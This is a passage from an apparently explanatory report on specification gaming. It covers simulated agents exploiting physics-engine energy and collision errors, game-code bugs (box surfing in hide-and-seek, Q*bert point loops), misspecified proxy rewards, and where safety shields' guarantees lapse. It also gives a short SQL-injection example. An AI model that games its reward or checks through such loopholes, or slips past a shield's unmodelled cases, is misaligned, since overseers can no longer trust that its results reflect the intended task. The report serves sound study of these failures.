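Batra and colleagues (2024) later saw almost the same behavior in a simulated humanoid, after removing a restriction instead of a capability. Environments of this type usually end the trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor, the penalties for the thrashing count against the earlier good steps, and the learning algorithm has trouble telling the good steps from the thrashing.

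The team's algorithm looked for gaits with every possible proportion of foot contact, and they wondered what it would find without the height limit. They had assumed that a proportion of zero was unreachable. They told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. The action space had always included the torques that produced this gait.

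So the height limit had prevented hip-sliding, which deleting a motor command might well not have done. The limit is part of the wrapper and changes the transition function so that the trial ends whenever the torso is too low, whichever torques brought the robot down. Because the limit restricts the outcome directly, the designer does not have to know all the ways of reaching it.

Other work on simulated walkers supports this, within limits. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) tried two cutoffs for a humanoid, ending the trial when its head came within 0.9 meters of its feet or within 1.1 meters of the ground. These ruled out falling, but the humanoid still tended to exploit looseness in the task, with "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits." In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated humanoid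 learned to ride a skateboard with the help of termination rules meant to stop it from earning reward without skating. Over three training runs, it kept one foot on the board and the other off it about 97.6 percent of the time, moving at roughly 0.27 meters per second. The free foot shuffled cautiously, close to the ground, because no termination rule required a proper stroke.

A penalty can sometimes replace early termination. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) describes walkers that earned more reward the higher they held their center of mass above a threshold, and lost 200 times the square of the shortfall in meters when they sank below it. A shortfall of 10 centimeters lowered the reward by 2 points, and one of 30 centimeters lowered it by 18. With this reward, the learning algorithm solved every task even without early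 termination, though more slowly.

### When a workaround is a solution

All these behaviors earned reward through an affordance nobody meant to provide, so they are exploits by definition. The two main collections of anecdotes are inconsistent about which are also valid solutions. Lehman and colleagues class the forced grasp and the swinging arm as bugs, but the elbow gait and Thompson's circuit as legitimate solutions. Dharna and colleagues call the hip-sliding gait an exploit, though they note that it closely resembles the elbow gait.

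Whether a workaround is a problem depends on why the designer took the ability away. Cully's team wanted gaits with little or no foot contact because a damaged robot might need them, so walking on the elbows is what they were looking for, provided it works on the physical robot. The forced grasp is harder to judge. It is a useful discovery if the aim was to learn what an arm with a broken hand can still do, but it spoils an experiment meant to study an arm that cannot grasp, and Lehman and colleagues do describe it as undermining the experimenters' intent. If someone had disabled the gripper to keep the arm from picking up something dangerous, the same movement would have been a safety failure.

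It also matters whether the behavior still works where the designer means to use it. Thompson's circuit distinguished the two signals perfectly, but a manufacturer who needed thousands of copies that worked in all weather would have to reject it. The radio fails as an oscillator even in the laboratory, because its frequency was unsteady and depended on nearby computers. It succeeded as an experiment in evolution, because Bird and Layzell had removed the capacitors to provoke an unconventional design and got one.

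The swinging arm only partly passes the second test. It reached its targets using real physical principles, but on a real robot the repeated whipping might wear out the elbow or hit someone nearby. The fitness function did not account for these risks, which would not have come up with a working motor.

### Making actions coarser

A designer can also limit an agent by making its actions less precise instead of removing them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) included an early test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a larger study of how more capable agents exploit faulty rewards. They built four environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Across these they wrote nine proxy rewards, each different from the true reward, which represented what the designer wanted. They trained agents on the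 proxy and measured the true reward. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the agents' neural networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly as the agents switched to a different kind of behavior.

In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but used the average speed of all cars as a proxy reward. Agents with small networks learned to merge from a ramp onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway moved faster, but the cars on the ramp stayed stuck and the average journey took longer.

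Pan and colleagues varied the precision of actions only in the traffic environment, where the action is a car's acceleration. They kept the network size fixed and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε, so a larger ε gave the agent coarser control. As they made the control finer, the proxy reward, which the agents were trained on, stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. The more precise agents apparently learned different policies that earned about the same proxy reward but were worse for the people in the cars.

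This is evidence that coarser actions can reduce the harm from a misspecified reward, in one environment and at one network size. It isn't evidence about bugs, because a real car can also stop on a ramp and the simulator was correct to allow it. Coarse control might hide some simulator errors, such as the wall that let a ramp through at one angle, but the experiment did not test that.

Pan and colleagues found a bug in Riverraid when they rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents halted the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so it survived without meeting any enemies. Agents in Riverraid choose among only eighteen actions and have no fine control.

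The COVID environment had an even smaller action space. Once a day, the agent could tighten restrictions on social contact by one stage, loosen them by one stage, or leave them unchanged. When the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, agents with larger networks tightened them sooner, before the public could see much sign of infection. With only these three actions, the agents still did well on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

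### Few actions and short trials

A small action space does help a designer when the trials are also short, because the designer can then try everything. If an agent chooses between two actions ten times in a row, there are only 1,024 possible sequences. In an environment without randomness and with a fixed starting state, running all of them reveals the entire feasible set, bugs included. No theory of the environment is necessary, and it doesn't matter whether the designer would have thought of the strange outcomes. (The test has to take place somewhere harmless. Pressing the button that cuts power to a million houses would reveal what it does, but at a high price.)

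The number of possible action sequences grows very quickly with the length of the trial. The COVID agents had three actions, and the benchmark Pan and colleagues made from the environment uses trials of 200 steps. That gives about 10⁹⁵ sequences, far more than anyone could run. Because the environment is also random, running a sequence once may not show every outcome it can produce. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears once in a thousand attempts, a tester has to repeat the right sequence about 3,000 times.

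Short trials can also exclude slow workarounds. OSCAR-6 had to repeat its swing to reach a distant target, so a time limit that allowed only one swing would have kept it from reaching such targets. But exploits are often shortcuts, and a time limit excludes the slowest behavior first. In the maze with the leaking wall, the exploit can succeed in 7 steps and the intended route needs 20, so any limit short enough to prevent the exploit also rules out the intended route.

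### How to compute a shield

When there are too many sequences to try, a designer who has a model of the environment can analyze its states instead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use this approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* to build a shield, a program that sits between the agent and the environment and blocks any action that could lead to a safety rule being broken. Like the safe masks described earlier, a shield checks the state at each step to determine which actions to block.

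In one of their examples, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-liter hot water tank, trying to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer first turns the safety rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks only what the rule requires, such as how long ago the valve last moved, and then writes a rough model of the tank. In the model, 1 to 2 liters flow in per second when the valve is open and none when it is closed, and 0 to 1 liter flows out per second either way. The model leaves out probabilities and energy, since it only has to allow everything the real tank can do.

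The next step combines the rule and the model into a two-player game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model, which gives 602 states for the tank. The environment picks the next observation from those the model allows, and then the controller picks a valve setting. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken.

A standard algorithm then finds the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, however the environment plays. The algorithm begins with every state in which the rule still holds. It discards any state where the environment has some move after which every valve setting leads outside the set. Discarding a state can make others unsafe, so the algorithm repeats the check until no more states drop out. The shield then permits the actions

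allowed(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where g is the current state of the game, l is the latest observation, and δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows if the agent takes action a.

For the tank, the result is easy to check by hand. The shield has to act before anything looks wrong, because the valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens. At 2 liters per second with no outflow, that would add 6 liters, so a level of 94 could reach 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3.

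The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions at each step, or it can let the agent choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent cannot break the rule under either version as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

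They tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the tank. The reported times for computing a shield were all about two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In most of the tests, the shielded agents also learned faster. The problems were small and had simple rules, and the model was exact for the grid worlds.

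### Where the guarantee lapses

The construction has to define what happens in the game when the environment does something the model doesn't allow. Alshiekh and colleagues count this as a win for the controller, merging all such cases into a single "paradise state" from which the controller can never lose. This is reasonable because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, and if the environment could do anything, the controller might have no winning strategy.

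The shield therefore takes no precautions against a transition that the model omits. Suppose the water pressure occasionally rises and 3 liters per second flow into the tank. At a level of 93 liters the shield still allows the agent to open the valve, and three seconds later 102 liters have gone into a tank that holds 100. The algorithm counted the extra inflow as a win, so it did not compute a safe response to it. Every action in the paradise state also counts as winning, so the shield stops restricting the agent from then on. The proof remains correct because it applies only to tanks with an inflow of at most 2 liters per second.

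A designer who learns about the pressure can easily repair the model by using 3 liters per second. The same calculation then rules out opening the valve above 90 liters. The designer only needs to know that the pressure can rise, not how often it does, so the model for a shield is easier to get right than the full transition function, in which every probability matters.

A cautious designer can also include transitions that might not exist, but the shield then blocks more actions. If the model of a maze lets the agent pass through any wall, a shield that must keep the agent on one side has to forbid pushing against every wall, and perhaps walking close to one. If the model lets the agent jump from anywhere to anywhere, no action is safe and no shield exists.

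The disabled gripper shows how hard it is to know what to include in the model. To guarantee that the arm never lifted the box, a designer could have computed a shield from a model in which disabled fingers stay shut. That shield would have allowed the fast sweep across the table, because in the model the sweep only pushes the box.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model, which they argue is unavoidable wherever an action's safety depends on the state. Later researchers have tried to reduce this need. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites work on adaptive shields for uncertain environments and on shields for black-box environments, whose inner workings the designer cannot inspect. A shield can learn its model from what it observes, but observation alone cannot rule out a transition that has not happened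 yet. For example, every recording of the disabled gripper before the first successful sweep would have shown its fingers closed, even though a sweep could open them.

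## Errors in simulated physics that agents exploit

A physics engine is a program that computes how simulated bodies move. Real motion is continuous, but a computer can calculate only a limited number of moments, so the engine advances time in steps of length h, often a hundredth of a second or less. At each step, and at no time in between, it adds up the forces on each body, uses them to update the body's velocity, uses the velocity to update the body's position, and then checks whether any bodies overlap.

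This works well for ordinary motion. An agent in training also tries movements that are unusually fast, small or awkward, and some of these make the engine add energy with no physical source or let one body pass through another. Such errors are part of the transition function, so limiting the agent's commands doesn't remove them.

### Energy from integration

Integration is the part of each step that turns forces into new velocities and positions. The simplest method, explicit Euler, computes both from the old values. Take a body on a frictionless spring, at distance x from its resting point and moving at velocity v. The spring pulls it back with acceleration w²x, where w is the angular frequency, which measures how fast the body oscillates (w = 20 is about three oscillations per second). The engine computes

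x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hw²x.

A real spring of this kind would keep its energy forever. Per unit of mass, that energy is E = ½(v² + w²x²). If we put the new values into this formula, the terms containing xv cancel, leaving

E′ = (1 + h²w²) E.

The engine therefore adds energy at every step, wherever the body is in its swing, and the gains compound. With h = 0.01 seconds, 100 steps multiply the energy by about 50 at w = 20, but by only 1.04 at w = 2.

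| Energy after one second, as a multiple of the start | w = 2 | w = 20 | w = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.01 s | 1.04 | 50 | 2.8 million |
| h = 0.005 s | 1.02 | 7.3 | 2,600 |
| h = 0.001 s | 1.004 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

A tester who watched only slow movements would probably not notice anything wrong. Shortening the step h helps, but the growth depends more strongly on w. Each second, the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(hw²). Halving the step halves that exponent but doubles the computing, and an agent can restore the exponent by moving about 1.4 times as fast.

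In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that set the torque at their joints. His simulator at first used a simple Euler method. Lehman and colleagues report that when he tried to evolve swimming, some creatures quickly twitched small parts of their bodies, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A mass on a spring is only a rough model of a swimming creature, but it shows why the parts were small and the twitches fast. A lighter mass on the same spring oscillates faster, with its frequency doubling when the mass falls to a quarter, and faster oscillation increases the integration error. Weaker joints might not have solved the problem, because much of the energy came from integration errors rather than the joints.

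Semi-implicit Euler, a common alternative, computes v′ as before but then uses the new velocity to update the position, so x′ = x + hv′. This takes no extra computing and keeps the quantity v² + w²x² − hw²xv exactly constant. The last term alternates between positive and negative as the body moves, so the energy fluctuates without growing. At w = 20 and h = 0.01, the energy stays within about 10 percent of a fixed value.

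If hw exceeds 2, which at h = 0.01 means more than about 32 oscillations per second, the motion still grows without limit. The exact result also holds only for an ideal spring, not for a creature with joints, drag and collisions. Fully implicit Euler, which also uses the new position to compute the force, divides the spring's energy by 1 + h²w² at every step, so fast twitching would lose energy. That leaves less to exploit, but it also makes real vibrations die out too soon.

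### Energy from overlapping bodies

Simulated solid objects, unlike real ones, pass into each other because the engine checks for contact only after it has moved them. Many engines then push the bodies apart as if a stiff spring lay between them. A spring of stiffness k compressed by a distance d stores ½kd² of energy. With k = 10,000 newtons per meter and an overlap of 2 centimeters, that is 2 joules, enough to lift a half-kilogram body 41 centimeters.

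If the body slowed down as it compressed the spring, the spring's energy came from the body's motion, and the engine adds none when the spring pushes back. But a body falling at 2 meters per second moves 2 centimeters in a step of 0.01 seconds, so it can be just above the ground at one step and 2 centimeters below the surface at the next without having slowed. Its kinetic energy is 1 joule, which should have compressed the spring by only 1.4 centimeters. It now has that joule plus the 2 joules in the spring. How much of the surplus becomes motion depends on the engine's damping and on how it computes the next few steps. The depth a body can reach before it meets any resistance is proportional to the step length h, and the stored energy is proportional to the square of the depth, so doubling the step can quadruple the surplus.

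Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of small cells, in a simulator that adjusted its time step for each robot. To save computing time, it estimated how unstable a robot was likely to be from its number of cells, and used shorter time steps for robots with more cells. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which gave them long time steps. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, the physics engine pushed them back up, and the resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the floor.

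A robot's body determined the step length, which the designers had treated as a technical setting, so the search that shaped the bodies also controlled how accurately the engine simulated them. The team raised the minimum size of a robot, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and changed how the step length was calculated. Raising the minimum size restricts what the search can choose, like deleting an action, and works only if no larger body also gets a step that is too long. The other two changes alter the transition function for robots of every size. Because the team made all three changes, the result doesn't show which were necessary.

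When Sims evolved creatures for jumping, some knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. In real physics, two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so they cannot lift the body by themselves. Either the faulty code broke that balance, or it drove a limb hard against the ground. An error of this kind is easy to trigger repeatedly because it needs only the creature's own body. Sims patched both faults, and the creatures later evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

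Walls also failed to restrict agents as expected in NERO, a video game released in 2005. Players train robots that evolve while the game runs, and they place walls around the robots to teach them to get past obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them up and over the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game's commercial engine. They don't describe the bug, but it was probably an error in how the engine handled contact with the wall. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls.

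### Collisions that the engine never registers

An engine that checks for overlap only at the end of each step can miss a collision. At 30 meters per second and a time step of h = 0.01 seconds, a body moves 30 centimeters per step. If a very small body flies at a wall 10 centimeters thick, the chance that one of its computed positions lies inside the wall is only one in three. Otherwise it is in front of the wall at one step and behind it at the next, and the engine detects no overlap to correct. An agent that can adjust its run-up by a few centimeters can learn to get through the wall every time.

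The designer can prevent this by using time steps shorter than 1/300 of a second, thicker walls or a speed limit. The engine can also check the whole path between two positions, though this takes more computation. A speed limit restricts the agent, but it covers only the bodies it is applied to, so if the agent can throw a box or knock a ramp across the room, those objects need the same limit.

Slow bodies can get through walls as well. When two bodies overlap, a physics engine often separates them along the shortest way out. If an agent pushes an object more than halfway into a thin wall, the shortest way out is on the far side, so the engine pushes the object through.

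### A force too large to store

Computers store most numbers in a fixed amount of memory, which limits how large they can be. A 16-bit counter, for instance, runs from 0 to 65,535. Adding 1 to the largest value returns the counter to 0, so it would record a force of 65,540 newtons as 4.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the cable, the hook, the airframe or the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers applied so much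 force that the calculation overflowed and sometimes recorded the force as zero, which counted as no stress and earned a perfect score.

Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but in the usual floating-point format, a number that is too large becomes infinity instead of rolling over. An integer overflow somewhere in the calculation would better explain the zero. An infinite force would presumably have given the controllers bad scores.

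A penalty for dangerous forces would not have caught the error, because it would have applied to the recorded force and so missed the controllers whose actual forces were most dangerous. Feldt then proposed that engineers deliberately use evolution to find software bugs, and others later recognized this as early work in what became search-based software engineering.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the hide-and-seek playground with the missing edge and leaking wall, and reports how much training most of the strategies took. The playground was simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics research. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40 percent, the seekers cannot move and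 nobody earns a reward. After that, the hiders earn 1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earn the opposite.

The agents are spheres, and none of their commands moves them upward. An agent can push itself in two horizontal directions, turn, and grab or lock in place the closest object in front of it. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

The accounts differ on how often hiders ran off endlessly in the version without an edge. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, while a summary of the findings by the technology publisher Packt says they learned to do it in rare cases. Both may be right if few hiders learned to run away and those that did always won.

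Accounts also differ on the penalty that the team added along with the walls. Dharna and colleagues write that it depended on how far an agent strayed, while Baker and colleagues describe a fixed reward of −10 for going too far outside a square 18 meters across. Baker and colleagues also write that the presence of outer walls varied at random between episodes, so in some episodes the penalty was probably the only boundary.

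If the penalty applies at every step outside the square, agents lose ten times as much per step as they earn for a step of successful hiding. If it applies only once, running away would still be worthwhile, since a hider who stays out of sight can earn up to 144 in the rest of the episode, before discounting. The penalty was apparently strong enough to keep the game inside the square, but running away within it remained a viable way to hide. When the researchers removed all the walls and trained one hider against one seeker, the hiders went back to running away behind boxes that they carried as shields.

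After about 25 million episodes of the full game, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to move a ramp to the shelter and jump in. They could climb without an upward command because the ramp turned a horizontal push into upward movement. Ten million episodes later, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

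The hiders also permanently removed ramps by pushing them through the wall. The shortest-way-out rule may explain this, but Dharna and colleagues say only that the hiders abused MuJoCo's contact physics. They don't say when in training this happened or describe a fix. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues penalized agents for taking an object outside, which would discourage the trick but not stop objects from passing through the wall. Packt adds that seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. This may be another case of an engine pushing overlapping bodies apart too hard.

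Baker and colleagues expected ramp defense to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, said it had not known that the environment allowed some of the strategies the agents found.

Box surfing is possible because the playground's movement command applies a force to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground, and nothing receives an opposite push. An agent standing on a box can therefore grab it and drag it along. A person standing on a real box can't slide it along by walking, because their feet push the box backward as hard as the box pushes them forward.

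Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but MuJoCo seems to have computed the motion correctly from the force it received. The error was in the rule that produced the force. The game's designers could have fixed this by applying the force only while the agent was touching the floor. Removing the grab command would also have stopped the surfing, but it would have prevented most of the shelter building that made the game interesting.

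Baker and colleagues do not report fixing box surfing themselves. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter, but a team of one or two hiders often ran out of time. For the seekers, the hiders' behavior is part of the environment, so locking a box restricts what the seekers can do. The restriction lasts only as long as the hiders keep locking boxes, and the seekers can still surf on any box left unlocked.

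About 270 million episodes passed between ramp defense and box surfing. A designer who stopped training at ramp defense would have concluded that locking the ramps kept the seekers out. Box surfing was probably not a fluke, because all six strategies also emerged, after longer training, when each agent had its own network.

In a related game from the same paper, the hiders had to protect food from seekers who could not move during the first half of the episode. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. They could do this because the seekers had been immobilized only by taking away their control over their own movement, which did not prevent other agents from pushing them.

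The game also penalized hiders who came too close to the outer walls once the seekers could move. The researchers tried changing this penalty, but the seekers ended up in the corner in every version. Without the penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers with half as much training as in the original version, and one hider stayed inside the trap. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the hiders stayed near the center and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. Learning this took twice as much training as in the original version.

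### Overlap in robot assembly

These errors matter more when a policy trained in simulation has to work on a real robot. Assembly is especially demanding because the parts fit together so tightly. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to insert pegs into holes with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 millimeters. They used NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors (GPUs).

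Their engine took 120 steps per second, the highest rate they considered practical. A peg moving at only 10 centimeters per second then travels 0.8 millimeters per step, which is more than the clearance. The researchers say that simulators of this kind cannot avoid some false overlap between parts, especially at real-time speed, and that an agent can exploit it to earn reward with a policy unlikely to work on a real robot.

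They left the engine as it was and changed what the agent learned from. After each simulated attempt, a program places 1,000 points on and inside the peg, finds which of them lie inside the material of the socket, and records the greatest depth, d. If d exceeds 1 millimeter, the learning algorithm ignores the attempt's total reward. Otherwise it multiplies the reward by

1 − tanh(d/ε),

where ε is a constant that sets how quickly the weight falls. With no overlap, the attempt counts in full. At d = ε, it keeps about 24 percent of its reward. (This works as a discount only if the reward is positive, since multiplying a negative one by 0.24 would improve it.)

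In this report's terms, this is incentive distortion, because the agent can still push the peg into the socket wall but gains less by doing so. The method also requires the designer to know which error to measure. It would not penalize a contact error that produces energy from nothing without much overlap.

Tang and colleagues compared four versions over 5,000 simulated trials each. Policies trained without the correction, with only the cutoff, or with only the weighting never succeeded in more than 40 percent of trials. Policies trained with both succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6 percent, depending on how much overlap the researchers allowed when counting successes.

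This is strong evidence that the correction helps an agent learn to insert pegs, but weaker evidence that the uncorrected agents were cheating. If they had been pushing pegs through the sides of the holes, their success rate should have been high when the researchers counted every insertion and lower when they excluded insertions with deep overlap. It stayed at or below 40 percent either way. The false contacts may have made the training signal too noisy. It is also unclear why both parts of the correction were necessary.

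The team then ran the policies on a real arm without further training. The arm fully inserted pegs in 46 of 60 attempts (77 percent), compared with 88.6 percent in simulation. With gears, it succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts (92.5 percent), compared with 82 percent in simulation. The test conditions differed, so the real and simulated rates are not strictly comparable. Still, a policy that relied on passing through solid material should have failed almost completely on real parts, but these policies usually succeeded. Failures on the real arm came mostly from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the socket.

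These figures are for the whole system, which included other training methods and a correction for the arm's positioning errors. Tang and colleagues tested the overlap correction on its own only in simulation, so its individual effect on the real robot is unknown. They also did not randomize the simulated physics, a common way to keep policies from depending on a simulator's peculiarities.

Another of their problems came from the friction and damping that engineers often add to keep a simulation stable, typically without checking the values against a real machine. The policies at first missed their target positions on the real arm, and removing this artificial damping from the simulator solved part of the problem. Damping can remove the spurious energy that an exploit needs, as it did for the soft robots, but too much of it trains a policy on dynamics that the real machine doesn't have.

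### A stronger optimizer in a familiar simulator

In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, Nathan Lambert describes what may be an old simulator error that an agent exploited only after the learning algorithm improved. He and his colleagues worked on model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose actions. Researchers usually adjust the many settings of such methods by hand, but the team optimized them automatically. They tested the result on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner in MuJoCo that is commonly used to compare learning algorithms.

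Lambert writes that the tuned agent's movement looked flashy to anyone who knew the environment. He presents it as simulator exploitation, and DeepMind added it to its list of specification gaming examples. His post gives neither a score nor a mechanism, so the case can't be assigned to integration, contact or any other type of error. It is weak evidence about MuJoCo, but it does suggest that years of use by weaker algorithms are not a good test of a simulator, since the team had improved the optimizer and left the agent's commands unchanged.

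Lambert thinks robotics has some protection, because physical machines respond slowly and policies that depend on a simulator's quirks tend to fail on real hardware. He expects less protection where agents act directly on software. For an agent that manages someone's email or bank account, the software is the real environment, so an exploit that works there affects that person directly.

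## Bugs in game code and in the software around the game

A physics engine makes errors because it can only approximate continuous motion. Most game rules, by contrast, are exact, since a door is either open or closed. Bugs in game code usually leave the program in a state its programmer never planned for, and it keeps running from there. A player or an agent can often cause this with the normal controls. Similar errors occur in the wrapper and in the verifier, the program that decides whether the agent has completed its task and gives the reward.

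### The intended machine and the implemented machine

Security researchers often describe a program as a finite state machine, with a finite set of states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input, much like a transition function P whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) sets out and revises a theory by the security researcher Thomas Dullien that compares two such machines: the intended machine, which the programmer has in mind, and the implemented machine, which the computer runs. The states of the implemented machine are the possible contents of memory, and a map γ assigns to each intended state the set of memory contents that represent it.

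In a hypothetical game, a key opens one door and then disappears. The intended machine has a state where the player holds the key in front of the closed door, and another where the door is open and the key is gone. Dullien calls memory contents that represent an intended state sane. The code gets from the first state to the second in two instructions, opening the door and then removing the key. Between them, memory contains an open door and a key in the player's hand, which matches no state of the intended machine. Dullien calls such a state transitory if every path from it leads to the sane state the programmer expected next.

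Now suppose leaving the room at that instant cancels the second instruction. The player leaves with the key, and the in-between state no longer leads reliably to the expected one. Dullien calls a state weird if it is neither sane nor transitory.

The player can exploit this with ordinary inputs, because the intended and implemented machines accept the same ones. At the next door, the "use key" button runs the same instructions as before, which find a key and open the door. The code never checks whether the key has already been used, because the programmer assumed that anyone holding it had not used it yet, which was true in every sane state. Each further button press can lead to another unintended state. Dullien calls the computations reachable from a weird state a weird machine. Removing a button from the controller removes it from both machines, but the remaining buttons still do things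 in the implemented machine that they could not do in the intended one.

Paykin and colleagues point out that Dullien's definition misses some exploits. Suppose the monsters in the game sometimes drop keys. Holding a key beside an open door is then a sane state, since the player might have got the key from a monster. The canceled instruction still gives the player a free key, but it does so through an unintended transition between two sane states, without any weird state. The leaking wall in the maze is the same kind of error, because the squares on both sides of it are ordinary places to stand.

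They therefore compare behaviors instead of states, and replace the machine in the programmer's head with a program V in a high-level language. A compiler translates V into a lower-level version, V↓, which the computer runs. Other code or a user supplies the program's surroundings. Surroundings A are an exploit if

there is no C such that B(C[V]) ↦ B(A[V↓]),

where C stands for any surroundings the high-level language allows, B for the resulting behavior, and ↦ for the relation between a high-level behavior and its low-level counterpart. In other words, A makes the compiled program do something that nothing could make the original do. In one of their examples, the original program takes a user's number and returns that user's record. The compiled version passes the input to a database as text, so someone who types "0 OR true" gets the records of every user. No number has that effect in the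 original.

This definition avoids guessing what a programmer had in mind, but it treats everything the high-level program allows as intended. Paykin and colleagues concede that, by their definition, a program that always stores passwords unencrypted would have no exploits. Similarly, behavior that follows from a game rule the programmer wrote down wrong would not count as an exploit. For games, it seems best to use Dullien's intended machine as P̂ and compare behaviors as Paykin and colleagues do.

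### Reprogramming a game through its controller

An input can even change which instructions a program runs. Paykin and colleagues describe a small program that repeats whatever the user types and has room for 64 characters. Longer text overwrites neighboring memory, including the location of the instructions the program will return to, so the user can choose which instructions run next.

Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, have done something similar using only the controller. Broadly, they move and collect objects in the game so that the numbers representing those objects in memory also form valid machine instructions. They then trigger a glitch that makes the processor read its next instruction from that part of memory. Players of *Super Mario World*, a 1990 console game, have used this method to jump from an early level to the closing credits and to run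 small games of their own.

The players added no buttons to the controller, which has about a dozen. Those buttons could only move a character around a fixed set of levels before the glitch, but afterward they could make the console do almost anything that a program of the available size can do.

People managed this because they had studied the console's memory and could plan backward from the instructions they needed. A learning agent would find it much harder, because arranging the objects brings no reward until the last step works. The agents in the cases below found simpler exploits that brought reward sooner.

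### Two loopholes in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s on eight Atari games, including Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their color while avoiding enemies. The agent saw the last four processed screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and acted through joystick movements. In each round, the algorithm made 798 variants of a neural network with 1.7 million parameters by adding random noise. Each variant played one game, and a weighted average of the best 50 became the network for the next round.

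The team trained three times on each game, using 400 processors for ten hours, and then tested each final policy in 30 playthroughs. On Q*bert, the three runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The best previous score by a learning agent was around 24,000.

The agent with the very high scores completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent rapidly gained points, reaching close to a million by the episode's limit of 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this an in-game bug and say they don't know its cause. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not heard of it.

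In Dullien's terms, the blinking level is probably a weird state. The blinking looks like a short transition between levels, which should end by itself whatever the player does. Here it did not end, and joystick input still worked and earned points. The agent needed only ordinary commands, combined into an unusual sequence of hops.

In the other loophole, the agent waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed it and died. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to win a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick. By another account, the game didn't count the jump as a lost life, which was already a known bug.

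How to classify the case depends on which of these happened. If the agent lost a life and earned it back, every rule worked as written, and the designers had overlooked what two of them allowed in combination. The wrapper also contributed, because the team let episodes continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Ending the episode at the first lost life would have made the loop worthless. If the game never counted the death, the code allowed an unintended transition between two ordinary states, a kind of error that Dullien's definition does not cover, and ending episodes at the first lost life would not have stopped it.

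### How narrow the route was

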